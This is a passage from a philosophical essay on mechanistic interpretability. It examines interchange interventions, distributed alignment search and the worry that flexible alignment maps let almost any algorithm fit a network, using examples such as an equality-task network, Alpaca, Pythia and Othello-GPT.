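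A component might count as a cause because of how the pattern was produced. In the network Guarini describes, the four units would first hold Jack's binding by itself, and the network would then add Jill's. Jack's binding would have been a token a moment earlier and would have helped to produce the sum. Tetzlaff mentions defenders of Smolensky who rely on this, arguing that a cause of a cause is also a cause. However, if the network then answers only the question of who is loved, it will answer "Jill" whoever the lover is, so Jack's binding doesn't explain the answer even though it helped to cause the pattern.

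It is more promising to ask what later layers respond to. A layer that reads only the lover treats (4, −2, 3, 1) and (1, 1, 2, 2) alike, because Jack is the lover in both. This picks out a property of the pattern, but it doesn't yet pick out a component to subtract:

| Subtract from (4, −2, 3, 1) | What is left | Lover | Loved |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 2, 2) | (3, −3, 1, −1) | (0, 0) | (3, 1), Jill |
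| (2, 0, 4, 0) | (2, −2, −1, 1) | (0, 0) | (2, −1), nobody |

Both subtractions remove Jack, but only the first leaves Jill in place. If later layers use both the lover and the loved one, there is exactly one vector whose subtraction removes the lover without changing the loved one. So which component carries a feature depends partly on what else the network uses.

Sensitivity alone is too weak a criterion. The network that exchanges the roles is sensitive to every direction in its four units, and "it reverses the second and fourth units" describes it more simply than "it exchanges the lover and the loved one". That step alone gives no reason to favour the roles over the units, so the case for the roles has to come from the rest of the network. If earlier layers set the lover according to the subject of a sentence, and later layers use the lover to answer questions about who loves whom, then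 the roles explain a series of steps that would otherwise look unrelated.

Sometimes no later layer can recover which sentences the network combined. Adding the network's pattern for "Jack loves Jill" to its pattern for "Bill loves Mary" gives the same result as adding those for "Jack loves Mary" and "Bill loves Jill", because both pairs of sentences contain the same four bindings. Smolensky gives the general form of this problem for strings of letters. If the network answered "Jill" when asked whom Jack loves, it would be wrong to explain the answer by saying that the summed pattern represented the first pair of sentences and not the second.

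For Texas, meeting the criterion requires evidence that later layers use differences along the proposed direction. Researchers can look for this evidence by swapping components between inputs. The direction may change with the prompt, just as the pattern for coffee changes between the cup and the can.

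## An equality network: testing a variable that no single unit carries

Swapping components between inputs is a good test only if researchers can predict what each swap should do. They can do this for a simple task in which a network receives four objects, w, x, y and z, and must output "true" if "w equals x" and "y equals z" have the same truth value, and "false" otherwise. The correct output is "true" for (A, A, B, B), where both pairs match, and for (A, B, C, D), where neither does. It is "false" for (A, B, C, C), where only the second pair matches.

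The psychologist David Premack introduced a version of this task in 1983, and researchers have since used it to test abstract reasoning in infants and animals. Geiger and colleagues write that two-year-olds and chimpanzees succeed only with the help of explicit symbols. Their circuit performs the same task with four binary inputs.

The obvious method is to compare the objects within each pair and then compare the two results. A network could instead keep a copy of w until the last step and do all the comparing there. Both methods always give the right answer, so we can't tell from a network's answers alone which one it uses.

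### One swap, made twice

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes a small hand-built network that first compares the objects within each pair. In a simplified version, each object is a single number, say 1 for a triangle and 2 for a square. Four units hold ReLU(w − x), ReLU(x − w), ReLU(y − z) and ReLU(z − y). The first two add up to p = |w − x|, and the last two add up to q = |y − z|. Later layers compute |p − q| − 0.99(p + q), and the network outputs "true" if the result is zero or less.

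An interchange intervention replaces part of a model's internal state on one input, the base, with the same part of its state on another input, the source. Let the base be (triangle, triangle, triangle, square) and the source (square, triangle, triangle, triangle). Someone who first compares the two shapes in each pair would judge the base's pairs "equal" and "unequal", and answer "false". The source's first pair is "unequal". If that judgement replaces the one for the base's first pair, both pairs count as "unequal" and the answer should become "true".

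The network behaves in the same way:

| | Four units | p | q | Result | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | false |
| Source | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | false |
| Base with the first two units from the source | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 | −1.98 | true |

The base and the source both lead to "false", so the swap can't have produced "true" by simply carrying over the source's answer.

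To compare the two models in general, researchers need an alignment, which gives each variable in the simpler model a set of units and a rule for translating those units' values into a value of the variable. The simpler model is a causal abstraction of the network if intervening on the network and then translating the outcome always gives the same result as translating the intervention and then carrying it out on the simpler model.

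In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues break every such alignment down into three operations. Here, that would mean ignoring the units in later layers, merging the first two units into one variable, and merging some of that variable's values, so that (1, 0) and (0, 1) both count as "unequal". They connect the merging of values with Yablo's pigeon, because a cause described in too much detail suggests the wrong contrasts.

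Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the simpler model predicts. A perfect score is 1.00. If "true" and "false" are equally common, guessing scores 0.50.

A probe would give weaker evidence than an intervention, because it can detect information that doesn't affect the output. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, discuss a network that adds three numbers, perhaps by storing the sum of the first two in one place. On the inputs 1, 2 and 3 it outputs 6. If it does store the sum there, replacing the activity in that place with the activity from the inputs 4, 5 and 6 should change the output to 4 + 5 + 3, or 12. The activity there may also be correlated with the third number, so a probe could read that number there too. But an output of 12 would show that any information the replacement carried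 about the new third number had no effect on the output.

### Swapping a direction

The hand-built network has separate units for each pair of objects, but a trained network may not, in which case swapping units can give a misleading result.

Suppose a layer of two units stores two variables, a and b, at an angle of 45 degrees to the units. When a is 1 and b is 0, the units hold (0.71, 0.71). When a is 0 and b is 1, they hold (−0.71, 0.71). When both are 1, they hold the sum of these patterns, (0, 1.41). An experimenter can recover a by adding the two units' values and multiplying by 0.71, and b by subtracting the first value from the second and multiplying by 0.71.

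| | Two units | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | (−0.71, 0.71) | 0 | 1 |
| Source | (0.71, 0.71) | 1 | 0 |
| Base with the first unit from the source | (0.71, 0.71) | 1 | 0 |
| Base with a from the source | (0, 1.41) | 1 | 1 |

Swapping the first unit alone changes both variables. To change only a, the experimenter has to rotate the patterns so that a and b become the coordinates, swap the first coordinate, and rotate back. This changes both units but leaves b at 1.

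*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which swapping a unit and swapping a rotated coordinate produce different outputs. The network rotates its two inputs by 20 degrees and answers "true" only if both are 1. Its two units hold (−0.34, 0.94) for the inputs 0 and 1, and (0.60, 1.28) for the inputs 1 and 1. The network answers "true" if the units add up to more than 1.8. Suppose the base is 0 and 1, the source is 1 and 1, and the experimenter wants to replace only the first input's contribution. The answer should change to "true". Swapping the first unit gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer stays "false". Swapping the first rotated coordinate gives (0.60, 1.28), which adds up to 1.88, so the answer changes to "true". An experimenter who tried only the units would wrongly conclude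 that the network had no separate variable for its first input.

In a trained network nobody knows the right angle beforehand. Geiger, Wu and colleagues look for it with a method they call distributed alignment search. If R is a rotation, h_b and h_s are the patterns on the base and the source, and P keeps the chosen coordinates and sets the others to zero, then a swap produces the pattern

R⁻¹[(1 − P)R h_b + P R h_s].

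The experimenters start with some rotation, make the swap, let the rest of the network run and compare the network's answer with the simpler model's prediction. They then adjust the rotation slightly so that the two are more likely to agree, keeping the network's weights fixed, and repeat this over many pairs of inputs.

A rotation keeps its coordinates at right angles, so changing one leaves the others unchanged. But it also yields only as many coordinates as there are units, so no rotation could separate A, B and C in the triangle, where two units held three features. Distributed alignment search therefore suits a representation spread over many units better than one superposed in the narrow sense.

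### What the search found

Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers on the equality task. Each object was a list of random numbers, and the networks answered perfectly even for objects that had not appeared in training. The researchers then searched each layer for two variables, one for whether w equals x and one for whether y equals z. These are the scores for the first hidden layer, with the first three rows from a network whose layers had 16 units:

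| What the researchers swapped | Interchange intervention accuracy |
|---|---|
| One rotated coordinate for each equality | 0.88 |
| Two rotated coordinates for each equality | 0.97 |
| Eight rotated coordinates for each equality | 1.00 |
| The best groups of neighbouring units | 0.60 |
| The units closest to the learned rotation | 0.73 |

The scores come from the best of three runs and were measured on the same data that the researchers used to find the rotation. In the second layer of the 16-unit network, no score was above 0.57, probably because the network had already combined the two equalities into an answer.

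The comparison with units is weaker than it looks. The search covered only groups of adjacent units, and a simple matching procedure reached 0.73, so the search missed better groups. There are 12,870 ways to split 16 units into two groups of eight. In the paper's timings, 32 tests took 31 seconds, so testing every split would have taken about three and a half hours. A perfect split seems unlikely because most of the learned directions lie at an angle to the units, but the experiment didn't rule one out.

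The perfect score also might not show that the layer represents equality. With eight coordinates for each equality, the two variables fill the whole layer. Each object in this network was a list of four numbers, so the eight coordinates for "w equals x" might just have held a copy of w and x. Swapping a copy of both objects would also swap whether they were equal, so every prediction would come out right.

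Something like this did happen in the paper's other experiment. The researchers trained BERT, an older language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. For example, if a man is talking to someone in a taxi, he is talking to someone in a car. They looked for a variable recording whether the first word entails the second, and scored 1.00 in the ninth layer. But when they divided that variable's coordinates further, they could swap the identity of one word with at least 0.97 accuracy. The coordinates that had seemed to store whether one word entails the other mostly stored the identities of the two words.

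The same check on the equality network scored 0.51, about the level of guessing. The score of 0.88 for a single coordinate is also evidence against a copy, since one number can hardly hold two lists of four. So the network seems to have computed in its first layer whether w and x were equal. But a perfect score does not establish what a variable represents, so researchers should test for more specific contents before concluding that the variable represents something abstract.

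### Prices in a language model

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, applied a version of the method to Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters. They told it to say yes only if a price lay between two limits, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars. Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time. The researchers then tested four ideas about what it computed on the way:

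| Variables tested | Highest score | Score with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| The midpoint between the limits | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The two limits together as one interval | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The first two ideas are compatible because the first leaves the check on the upper limit to the final step. Both did much better than the random rotations, while the other two did only slightly better. A score can exceed Alpaca's own 85% because a swap sometimes corrects an answer the model would have got wrong.

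Wu and colleagues also checked whether the variables kept their role when the prompt changed. A rotation learned with the limits 5.49 and 8.49 scored 0.95 with the limits 2.51 and 5.51. When the researchers put irrelevant text before the instruction, or asked for "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No", the score for both limits fell only from 0.86 to 0.83. In successful runs, each variable took up 5% to 10% of the 4,096 coordinates, or roughly 200 to 400. So researchers could alter the variable "above the lower limit" and predict the effect on the answer over a fair range of prompts, even though the model has no unit for it.

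### A role without a part

In the equality network, the experimenters could replace "w equals x" with "w differs from x", leave the other equality alone, and correctly predict the network's answer. The equality they changed therefore has its own causal role, even though no separate set of units carries it. The coordinates they changed were combinations of units that also helped to carry the other equality.

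The swaps also test whether other patterns with the same content would have had the same effect. Many different pairs of objects are unequal, and they produce different patterns in the first layer. When the experimenters inserted "unequal" from one source after another, the answer kept changing as predicted. The inserted values came from the network's own activity on real inputs, which weakens the objection that the intervention changed the answer by forcing the network into an unnatural state. The objection still has some force, because combining coordinates from two inputs can produce a pattern that no input would produce.

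Geiger, Harding and Icard build on results like these to explain computational explanation as a kind of causal explanation. They hold that a system implements an algorithm if we can redefine the system's variables, for example by a rotation, and then group the new variables so that the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the result.

The account uses conditions much like Millière and Buckner's to determine what the new variables represent. The vehicles of representation can be quite abstract. The philosopher Nicholas Shea suggested that in neural networks they might be sets of points in the space of activation patterns. This fits the equality network, where one region of that space corresponds to "equal" and another to "unequal".

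But on this account, a good explanation requires more than showing that a network implements an algorithm. Geiger and colleagues imagine a child who has learned the equality task with a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and who can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If the child really compares each pair and then compares the results, the task should still be easy with arrows in place of faces. If the child fails, the child's representation of sameness worked only within a limited domain. Wu and colleagues ran a small test of this kind when they changed the limits, and changing dollars to Turkish lira would be a harder one. Such tests matter more if, as critics charge, researchers can find almost any algorithm in almost any network by redividing its internal activity flexibly enough.

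I think this division between implementing and explaining is useful, but it fits claims about single answers less well, since those don't have to cover any minimum range of inputs. For them, generalisation is evidence that the experimenters chose a variable the network uses rather than one that happened to fit the inputs they tried.

### Patterns in populations of neurons

A 2026 conference abstract, *Population-Level Representations and Computations Afford Causal Explanations*, makes a similar argument about brains. Many cortical neurons respond to mixtures of several things, so attempts to find a separate part for each variable in a task tend to fail. Neuroscientists often instead describe the activity of a whole population as a point in a space with one dimension for each neuron. During a task, the point tends to stay close to a surface with far fewer dimensions, called a manifold, and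 its position there varies with what the animal is judging.

The abstract argues that position on the manifold can be a cause, because Woodward's interventionist conditions don't specify a level of description. It also argues that the cause is better stated at the level of the population. The patterns remain stable across animals and behavioural states, and even when the population of neurons itself changes. A particular neuron's activity would then be too specific a cause, as scarlet was in the pigeon example.

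According to the abstract, such a model does more than redescribe the computation, because experimenters can intervene on the population's variables independently and change specific properties of the computation. The equality task supports this. A model that compares the pairs first and a model that keeps a copy of w describe the network's ordinary behaviour equally well, so that behaviour gives no reason to prefer either. But the two models predict different results after swaps, and the tests on the trained network favoured the first.

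The causal claim is harder to test in brains, because nobody can set every neuron in a monkey's cortex to a chosen value. The abstract points to recent work with precise methods of stimulation. Such work, more than the models' fit to recordings, will probably determine whether the variables are causes.

### Producing or programming

A critic may accept all this and still ask whether a rotated coordinate produces anything. In the 45-degree example, the critic may say that only the two units produce anything, and that *a* is just something we calculate from them.

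But the rotation can be reversed, so a and b together fix the values of both units, just as the units fix a and b. A navigator can give a ship's position as distances north and east, or as distances north-east and north-west, and neither pair is more real. If the two units together have causal effects, then so do a and b together. And a alone is no more abstract than a single unit. Knowing that a is 1 doesn't determine b or the units' values, just as knowing the first unit's value doesn't determine a or b.

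The critic has a better argument from ReLU, which a network applies to each unit separately, not to each direction, so units do have a special role in producing a pattern. But they have no special role in the pattern's effects. The next layer starts by taking weighted sums, and a weighted sum can respond to a and ignore b as easily as it can respond to one unit and ignore the other. It is therefore reasonable to count a direction as a cause at the level of units when explaining how an existing pattern produces an output.

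The judgement that w equals x corresponds to a range of readings along the coordinates, any of which leads to the same answer. Representing w and x as equal means having some reading in that range. On Jackson and Pettit's account, this is a programming property. It explains the answer by ensuring that a suitable reading was present, and that reading along the direction helps to produce the answer. The objects' actual equality is distinct from both the reading and the representation. It is an earlier cause of the reading, and it can be absent when the network makes a mistake.

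### What a score of 0.90 licenses

Perfect scores are rare outside small networks. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes interpretability research on large models as aiming at approximate causal abstraction, which tolerates some wrong predictions. It is not obvious how many predictions can be wrong before a causal claim should be rejected.

A score of 0.90 can overstate how well the proposed variable controls the answer, because many swaps should leave the answer unchanged. Suppose 50 of 100 swaps should change the answer. Swapping coordinates that have no effect would still score 0.50. If the score is 0.90 and all ten failures are among the swaps that should have changed the answer, the variable controlled the answer in only 40 of those 50 cases. Reporting the two kinds of swap separately would show this.

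The score is also an average over the inputs the experimenters chose. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues define approximate abstraction relative to a measure of disagreement, a set of interventions with a probability for each, and a statistic such as the mean. They note that others have used the largest disagreement instead of the mean. By that stricter standard, a score of 0.90 would fail, because a single wrong answer would be enough. Ten failures scattered at random would also differ from ten that all involved prices within a few cents of a limit, because the claim could be narrowed to exclude such prices.

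None of this rules out a causal explanation. Jackson and Pettit require only that the programming property makes a suitable producer probable, and nine times out of ten seems probable enough. List and Menzies's definition is stricter, and a score of 0.90 meets it only if the failures occur outside the situations that count as relevantly similar. As with the Dallas sentence, a high average doesn't guarantee an effect on any particular input.

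A low score proves less than a high one because, as Wu and colleagues point out, the search may miss variables that a network stores nonlinearly, and researchers can test only the algorithms they think of. In the equality experiment, for example, the search for both equalities scored 1.00 with eight coordinates each, but a search for "w equals x" alone, with the same number of coordinates, scored 0.90. If both searches used the same trained network, the rotation that worked for both equalities would also have worked for one of them. The lower score would then mean that the search for one equality failed to find a good rotation, not that the network lacked the variable.

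Some disagreement between the algorithm and the network may even be necessary for saying that the network misrepresents something. Geiger, Harding and Icard imagine a network that compares pairs correctly except for two unequal objects that put it in the state it normally enters for equal ones. The network seems to misrepresent these objects as equal, which would explain its wrong answer. But a slightly different algorithm with the exception built in would predict every swap perfectly. Its variable would stand for "equal, or this particular pair", and the network would be representing that correctly. Calling the answer a mistake therefore requires a reason to prefer the simpler algorithm despite its lower score. Geiger and colleagues suggest that simpler algorithms may predict better on new inputs, or that a larger system may treat the odd answer as an error and correct it. The first reason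 can apply to a network whose weights no longer change, but the second requires something that corrects the answer.

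## Untrained networks that match any algorithm: when the test is too easy to pass

The equality experiment used rotations, which only turn a layer's activity to a new set of axes, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows other maps. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with a wider range of alignment maps. An alignment map is any reversible rule that turns a layer's activation pattern into a new list of numbers. The swap then works as it did with the rotated coordinates. Besides using rotations, Sutter and colleagues trained small reversible neural networks as maps. These networks can bend and stretch the space of patterns in very complicated ways.

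The trained network's scores fell substantially in its third layer with rotations, but were close to perfect in every layer with the more powerful maps. The researchers then tried an untrained network with random weights. It scored over 80% on this test, where guessing scores about 50%.

Sutter and colleagues got a stronger result with Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences about two people. If Juana and Kristi found a mango and the text goes on "Kristi gave it to", the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses one internal variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. The Pythia models with 31 and 70 million parameters can't do this task even after full training. Yet the researchers found maps that scored 100% on untrained models of every size they tried, up to 410 million parameters, even though a model with random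 weights has not learned to track the giver.

### How a map can do the computing

Suppose the equality task has a finite list of inputs, each with a serial number. Input 17 is (A, A, B, C) and input 42 is (A, B, C, C). A layer of an untrained network responds to each input with a different pattern. Someone who wants a perfect score can build a map as follows:

1. Translate the pattern for input 17 into (17, 17), the pattern for input 42 into (42, 42), and so on. Label the first number "whether w equals x". The label is true in a sense, because the serial number identifies the whole input.
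2. Take input 17 as the base and input 42 as the source, and swap the first number. This gives (42, 17), which no input produces.
3. Work out what the algorithm predicts. The base's pairs are "equal" and "unequal", so its answer is "false". With the source's first judgement, both pairs are "unequal", so the answer should become "true".
4. Choose an activation pattern that makes the network answer "true", and let the map turn (42, 17) back into that pattern.

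The builder repeats this for every pair of inputs, using a new pattern each time so that the map stays reversible. The builder compared A with B while filling in the table, so every swap has the predicted result even though the network never made that comparison.

Sutter and colleagues' theorem generalises this construction. It says that any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network, given five assumptions:

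- The possible inputs can be numbered, as sentences and digital images can.
- Different inputs always produce different patterns, in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some pattern that would produce it.
- The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answers when nobody intervenes.

These assumptions are fairly weak. The researchers prove that, if rounding is ignored, the second almost certainly holds for randomly weighted transformers, the type of network behind current language models. ReLU can violate it by turning different negative totals into zero.

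The theorem doesn't cover the untrained networks, because they violate its last assumption, but the construction suggests why they can pass the test anyway. Any swap between two different inputs produces a combination that never occurs when the network runs normally, so the map can supply the answer, and the network's own answers matter only when nothing is swapped.

A map can be hard to find even when a theorem proves that it exists. In the equality experiment, an algorithm that kept a copy of the first object scored about 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited size of their maps, since other tests suggested that the layer does encode the object. But nonlinear maps are already in use. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which describes a competition to locate variables in language models, lists best-layer scores of up to 100 for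 one of them. Such a score could be due to the model or to the map.

### Rocks, walls and counterfactuals

Philosophers encountered this problem much earlier. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, a machine that moves between a limited number of states by fixed rules. Suppose a program alternates between "on" and "off", and a rock passes through four slightly different physical states in four minutes. If we call the first and third states "on" and the others "off", the rock has run the program. John Searle similarly claimed that a wall implements a word-processing program.

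David Chalmers replied in 1996 that the relabelling covers only what the rock happened to do. A program also determines what would have happened from other states and with other inputs, and we can't reliably infer that from the rock's labels. He also required the system's state to have separate parts that match the parts of the program's state. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) answers Putnam similarly, pointing out that a wall doesn't produce independent outputs in response to different inputs.

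None of this rules out the serial-number map. A network does respond differently to different inputs, and the map makes every counterfactual in the algorithm true. Geiger and colleagues, who connect Sutter's theorem with Putnam and Searle, note that the interventions are also modular. But they are modular only because the map also defines the other variables. Sutter's theorem in effect proves Franklin-Hall's complaint that interventionists let almost anything count as a variable.

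If the separate parts that Chalmers requires had to be groups of units, his requirement would block the theorem. But it would also rule out the trained equality network, whose variables appeared only after a rotation, and most claims about features.

Geiger and colleagues accept that the network implements the algorithm, but rely on their distinction between implementing and explaining. For one precisely defined set of inputs and outputs, however, they find it hard to see what anyone could demand beyond implementation.

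Claims about single answers seem to demand more than passing the test. Suppose an untrained network happens to answer "false" to input 17. According to the map, it did so because it represented w and x as equal. But other inputs with the same two judgements get whatever answers the random weights produce, so this explanation fails Pettit's condition that the lower-level properties must generally lead to the effect. A trained network that solved the task by another method would pass that check. Detecting that method also requires checking whether the swapped activity changes the answer by a route the network normally uses.

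### A pathway that is silent in normal running

Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that even a swap along a single direction can use the wrong route. Their example is a network with three hidden units. The first records the input, but nothing reads it. The second is zero on every input, although it would affect the output if it weren't. The third carries the input to the output. Let the output be twice the second unit plus the third:

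| | Three units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Base, with input 1 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Source, with input 3 | (3, 0, 3) | 3 |
| Base with the third unit from the source | (1, 0, 3) | 3 |
| Base with the reading along (1, 1, 0) from the source | (2, 1, 1) | 3 |

The direction (1, 1, 0) doesn't carry the input to the output, though a researcher might conclude that it does because the last two swaps have the same effect. The swap along this direction takes the difference between the inputs from the first unit and puts half of it into the second, which then affects the output for the first time.

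Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. To detect it, they remove the part of the direction that has no effect on later computation and repeat the swap. Here that leaves only the second unit, which is zero in both runs, so the swap changes nothing. They also compare how much each part varies across ordinary inputs.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) answered that this definition can also count intuitive and desirable explanations as illusions, and that the practical cases came from the way Makelov and colleagues, who included Geiger, trained and evaluated their interventions. The reply is right that an unread part doesn't discredit a direction. If a layer writes the same content into two units and the next layer reads only one, the direction (1, 1) has an unread part but still carries the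 content. The problem in the three-unit network is that the unit that changes the output never varies when the network runs normally.

One might therefore require that a swap never produce an unnatural pattern. That requirement would be very strict. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) compared three common methods, including the search for rotations, and found that all three push activity away from its natural distribution.

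The requirement would also miss some cases. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number. They add a unit with no outgoing connections that records whether the subject is a man or a woman. Swapping along a direction halfway between this unit and the direction that controls the verb's number can make "the woman" take "are". The model normally uses the verb-number direction, so the swap may well produce a pattern that the model reaches on other sentences.

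They found a linear map with this effect, only slightly more flexible than a rotation, in an unaltered Pythia model with a billion parameters. This map would mislead no one, because nobody would propose that English verbs agree with gender. Their other case is more worrying. A published benchmark had suggested that models add two-digit numbers using a variable for carrying the one. In Llama 3.1, with eight billion parameters, the same kind of map let the researchers control this variable. When they took its value from 18 + 11, which needs no carrying, and put it into 27 + 64, the answer tended to change from 91 to 81.

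But when they deleted the two dimensions they had found with the map, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. So the swap controlled the answer through activity that the model hardly needed. As with Alice's second reason for going to her office, the researchers acknowledge that another part of the model may have taken over after the deletion. The result is evidence against this location for the variable, but it doesn't show that the model adds without carrying.

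Effects can also be too large. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, note that replacing a learned part of a layer often changes the output more than replacing the layer's whole state. This can happen in the three-unit network. Between inputs 1 and 3, a swap along (1, 1, 0) adds 2 to the output, a swap of the third unit adds 2, and a swap along (1, −1, 0) subtracts 2. Together they add 2, the same as a complete swap. Someone who made only the first two swaps would add 4 and might think they had isolated the variable especially well.

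In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, a swap along one learned direction just before the output changed the verdict on film reviews three times as much as replacing the entire review. Most of this kind of excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the direction to match the effect of the complete change instead of making the effect as large as possible. They recommend reporting the whole-state swap alongside the learned one, which takes little extra work because it requires no training.

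### Several perfect explanations of one network

Even a test restricted to groups of whole units may not single out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough to check every group of units. Several algorithms compute XOR, such as "either, but not both" and "the first without the second, or the second without the first". They tested two such algorithms, and both passed every swap, each in several different places in the network.

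Starting from the network instead of an algorithm gave the same result. Many smaller parts of the network computed XOR perfectly by themselves, and each allowed several consistent readings of what its units meant. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they address the same behaviour with the same kind of simplification but give different algorithms, or put the same algorithm in different places. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the more general point that exact agreement under interventions doesn't reveal where each variable is.

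XOR has only four possible inputs, which give just 16 combinations of base and source, so some agreement by chance is likely. Some of the rivals may also be compatible. A network could compute both "either" and "both" and use each of them, even if one would be enough. Both causal claims would then be true, and it would be a mistake to call either one *the* algorithm. Méloux and colleagues ask whether explanations need to be unique, and suggest that they may not need to be for someone who only wants to predict or control a network.

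That seems too loose for a claim about why a network gave one answer. "It judged the first pair equal" and "it kept a copy of w until the end" can both support perfect control, but they describe different ways of reaching the same answer. If only one happened, further tests should be able to distinguish them, as the test for word identities did with BERT.

### Which maps to allow

Sutter and colleagues write that researchers who use only linear maps may miss variables that a network stores nonlinearly, but that allowing any map makes the test uninformative. They know of no principled way to weigh a map's complexity against its score, and they advise deciding case by case.

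It makes sense to favour linear maps, which include rotations, because each layer begins by computing weighted sums. These can take a linear reading in one step but could not look up a serial number in a table. That justifies the restriction to linear maps, except where there is evidence of another code, when the restriction is only a convenience. Geiger and colleagues cite such evidence from small networks trained to repeat strings, in which the direction of a pattern gives the symbol and its size gives the position. They knew of no nonlinear causal variable in a large pretrained language model.

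The maps for gender and for carrying were linear, so requiring linearity isn't enough either. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also limits how much a linear map can stretch a pattern. This should help, because the proof in *Parasite Features* relies on magnifying a small difference between inputs until it is large enough to change the answer. But under stricter assumptions, *Parasite Features* proves a similar result for rotations, which don't stretch anything.

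A more general proposal is to allow any map that is no more complex than what later layers can compute, but the result depends on which later layers we count. If we count all of them, the raw input already represents whether w equals x, because together they can work that out from the input. If we count only the next layer's first step, the proposal again allows only linear maps.

A better test is whether later layers use a feature when the model runs normally. They could use the subject's gender when choosing a verb, but they don't. *Parasite Features* includes a check for this. In the genuine case of number agreement, sentences with singular subjects already lie in the region where an intervention produces a singular verb, and those with plural subjects lie in the plural region. In the gender case, sentences about men and women are clearly separated, but all of them lie in the singular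 region, so the difference between them doesn't affect the verb until someone intervenes. Restricting the test to normal running is principled because the claim that a feature caused the model's answer is about what happens without intervention.

Researchers can also choose directions without looking at their effects. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) looks for groups of directions that carry little information about one another. This criterion would exclude (1, 1, 0) in the three-unit network, because the readings along (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0) are always the same. The paper also follows Makelov and colleagues' advice to make swaps in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a transformer adds its results. Both precautions are sensible, but a feature could be a real cause and still be correlated with another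 feature.

Testing on new inputs works well against maps that memorise. Sutter and colleagues' maps held up on new sentences with familiar names but failed when all the names were new. The serial-number table has no entries for new inputs. Geiger and colleagues favour this test, and it is well justified for claims about how a network handles a task in general. But the gender map also worked on sentences it was not trained on, because the directions it joins are themselves general. And a variable that applies only to a narrow range of inputs can still be a real cause within that range.

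*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) tries to find that range. It starts from an imperfect alignment, with a score of about 0.78 in one example, and looks for a subset of inputs on which the swaps work. This can make a vague claim precise, but if the researchers can describe the subset only as the inputs that passed, they have the same freedom as before, now in choosing the inputs.

Simplicity is harder to assess. With 1,000 inputs, the serial-number map needs an entry for each of 999,000 ordered pairs, so it is as long as the list of results it is supposed to explain. Rejecting such a map is principled, because it summarises nothing. Among shorter maps, simplicity depends on the language used to describe them, and preferring the simplest is mostly a matter of convenience. That preference also doesn't rule out the gender map, which needs only two directions. Researchers had the same dispute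 about how complex a probe should be and, according to Sutter and colleagues, never resolved it.

The Pythia model with 410 million parameters began to master the task about the two people after about 3,000 training steps. The most powerful maps scored almost perfectly from the start, while the scores with rotations rose roughly in line with the model's ability. The untrained network is therefore a useful control, because if a method finds a variable equally well before and after training, its success is no evidence that training put the variable there. Sutter and colleagues feel that the match between rotations and ability favours linear representation, but say that they can't justify this formally.

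Training history should not be a condition for counting something in a network as a cause. The hand-built equality network was never trained, but its comparisons still affect its answers.

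## Board positions in a network trained on Othello moves

Researchers testing the equality network had to guess which variables it might compute. A board game offers a richer variable, the position of the pieces, which anyone can work out from the moves. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on Othello moves and looked for a representation of the board inside it.

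In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, which starts with four discs in the middle. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the mover's discs. The trapped discs then change colour, so one move can alter many squares.

The transformer, Othello-GPT, learned to predict the next move from 20 million games of random legal moves. It received each game only as a list of moves, such as E3 followed by D3, without the rules or the board. Its top prediction was illegal in only 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorisation can't account for this, because a network trained without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

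### Changing the board inside the network

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the activity in one layer. Probes with a hidden layer misclassified as few as 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% when the network was untrained. To test whether the network uses the board it represents, the researchers gave it part of a game and adjusted the activity until the probe's output for one square changed to a different colour. They repeated the adjustment in each layer from the fourth onwards. If the network's predictions depend on the represented board, they should then match the moves that would be legal on the altered board.

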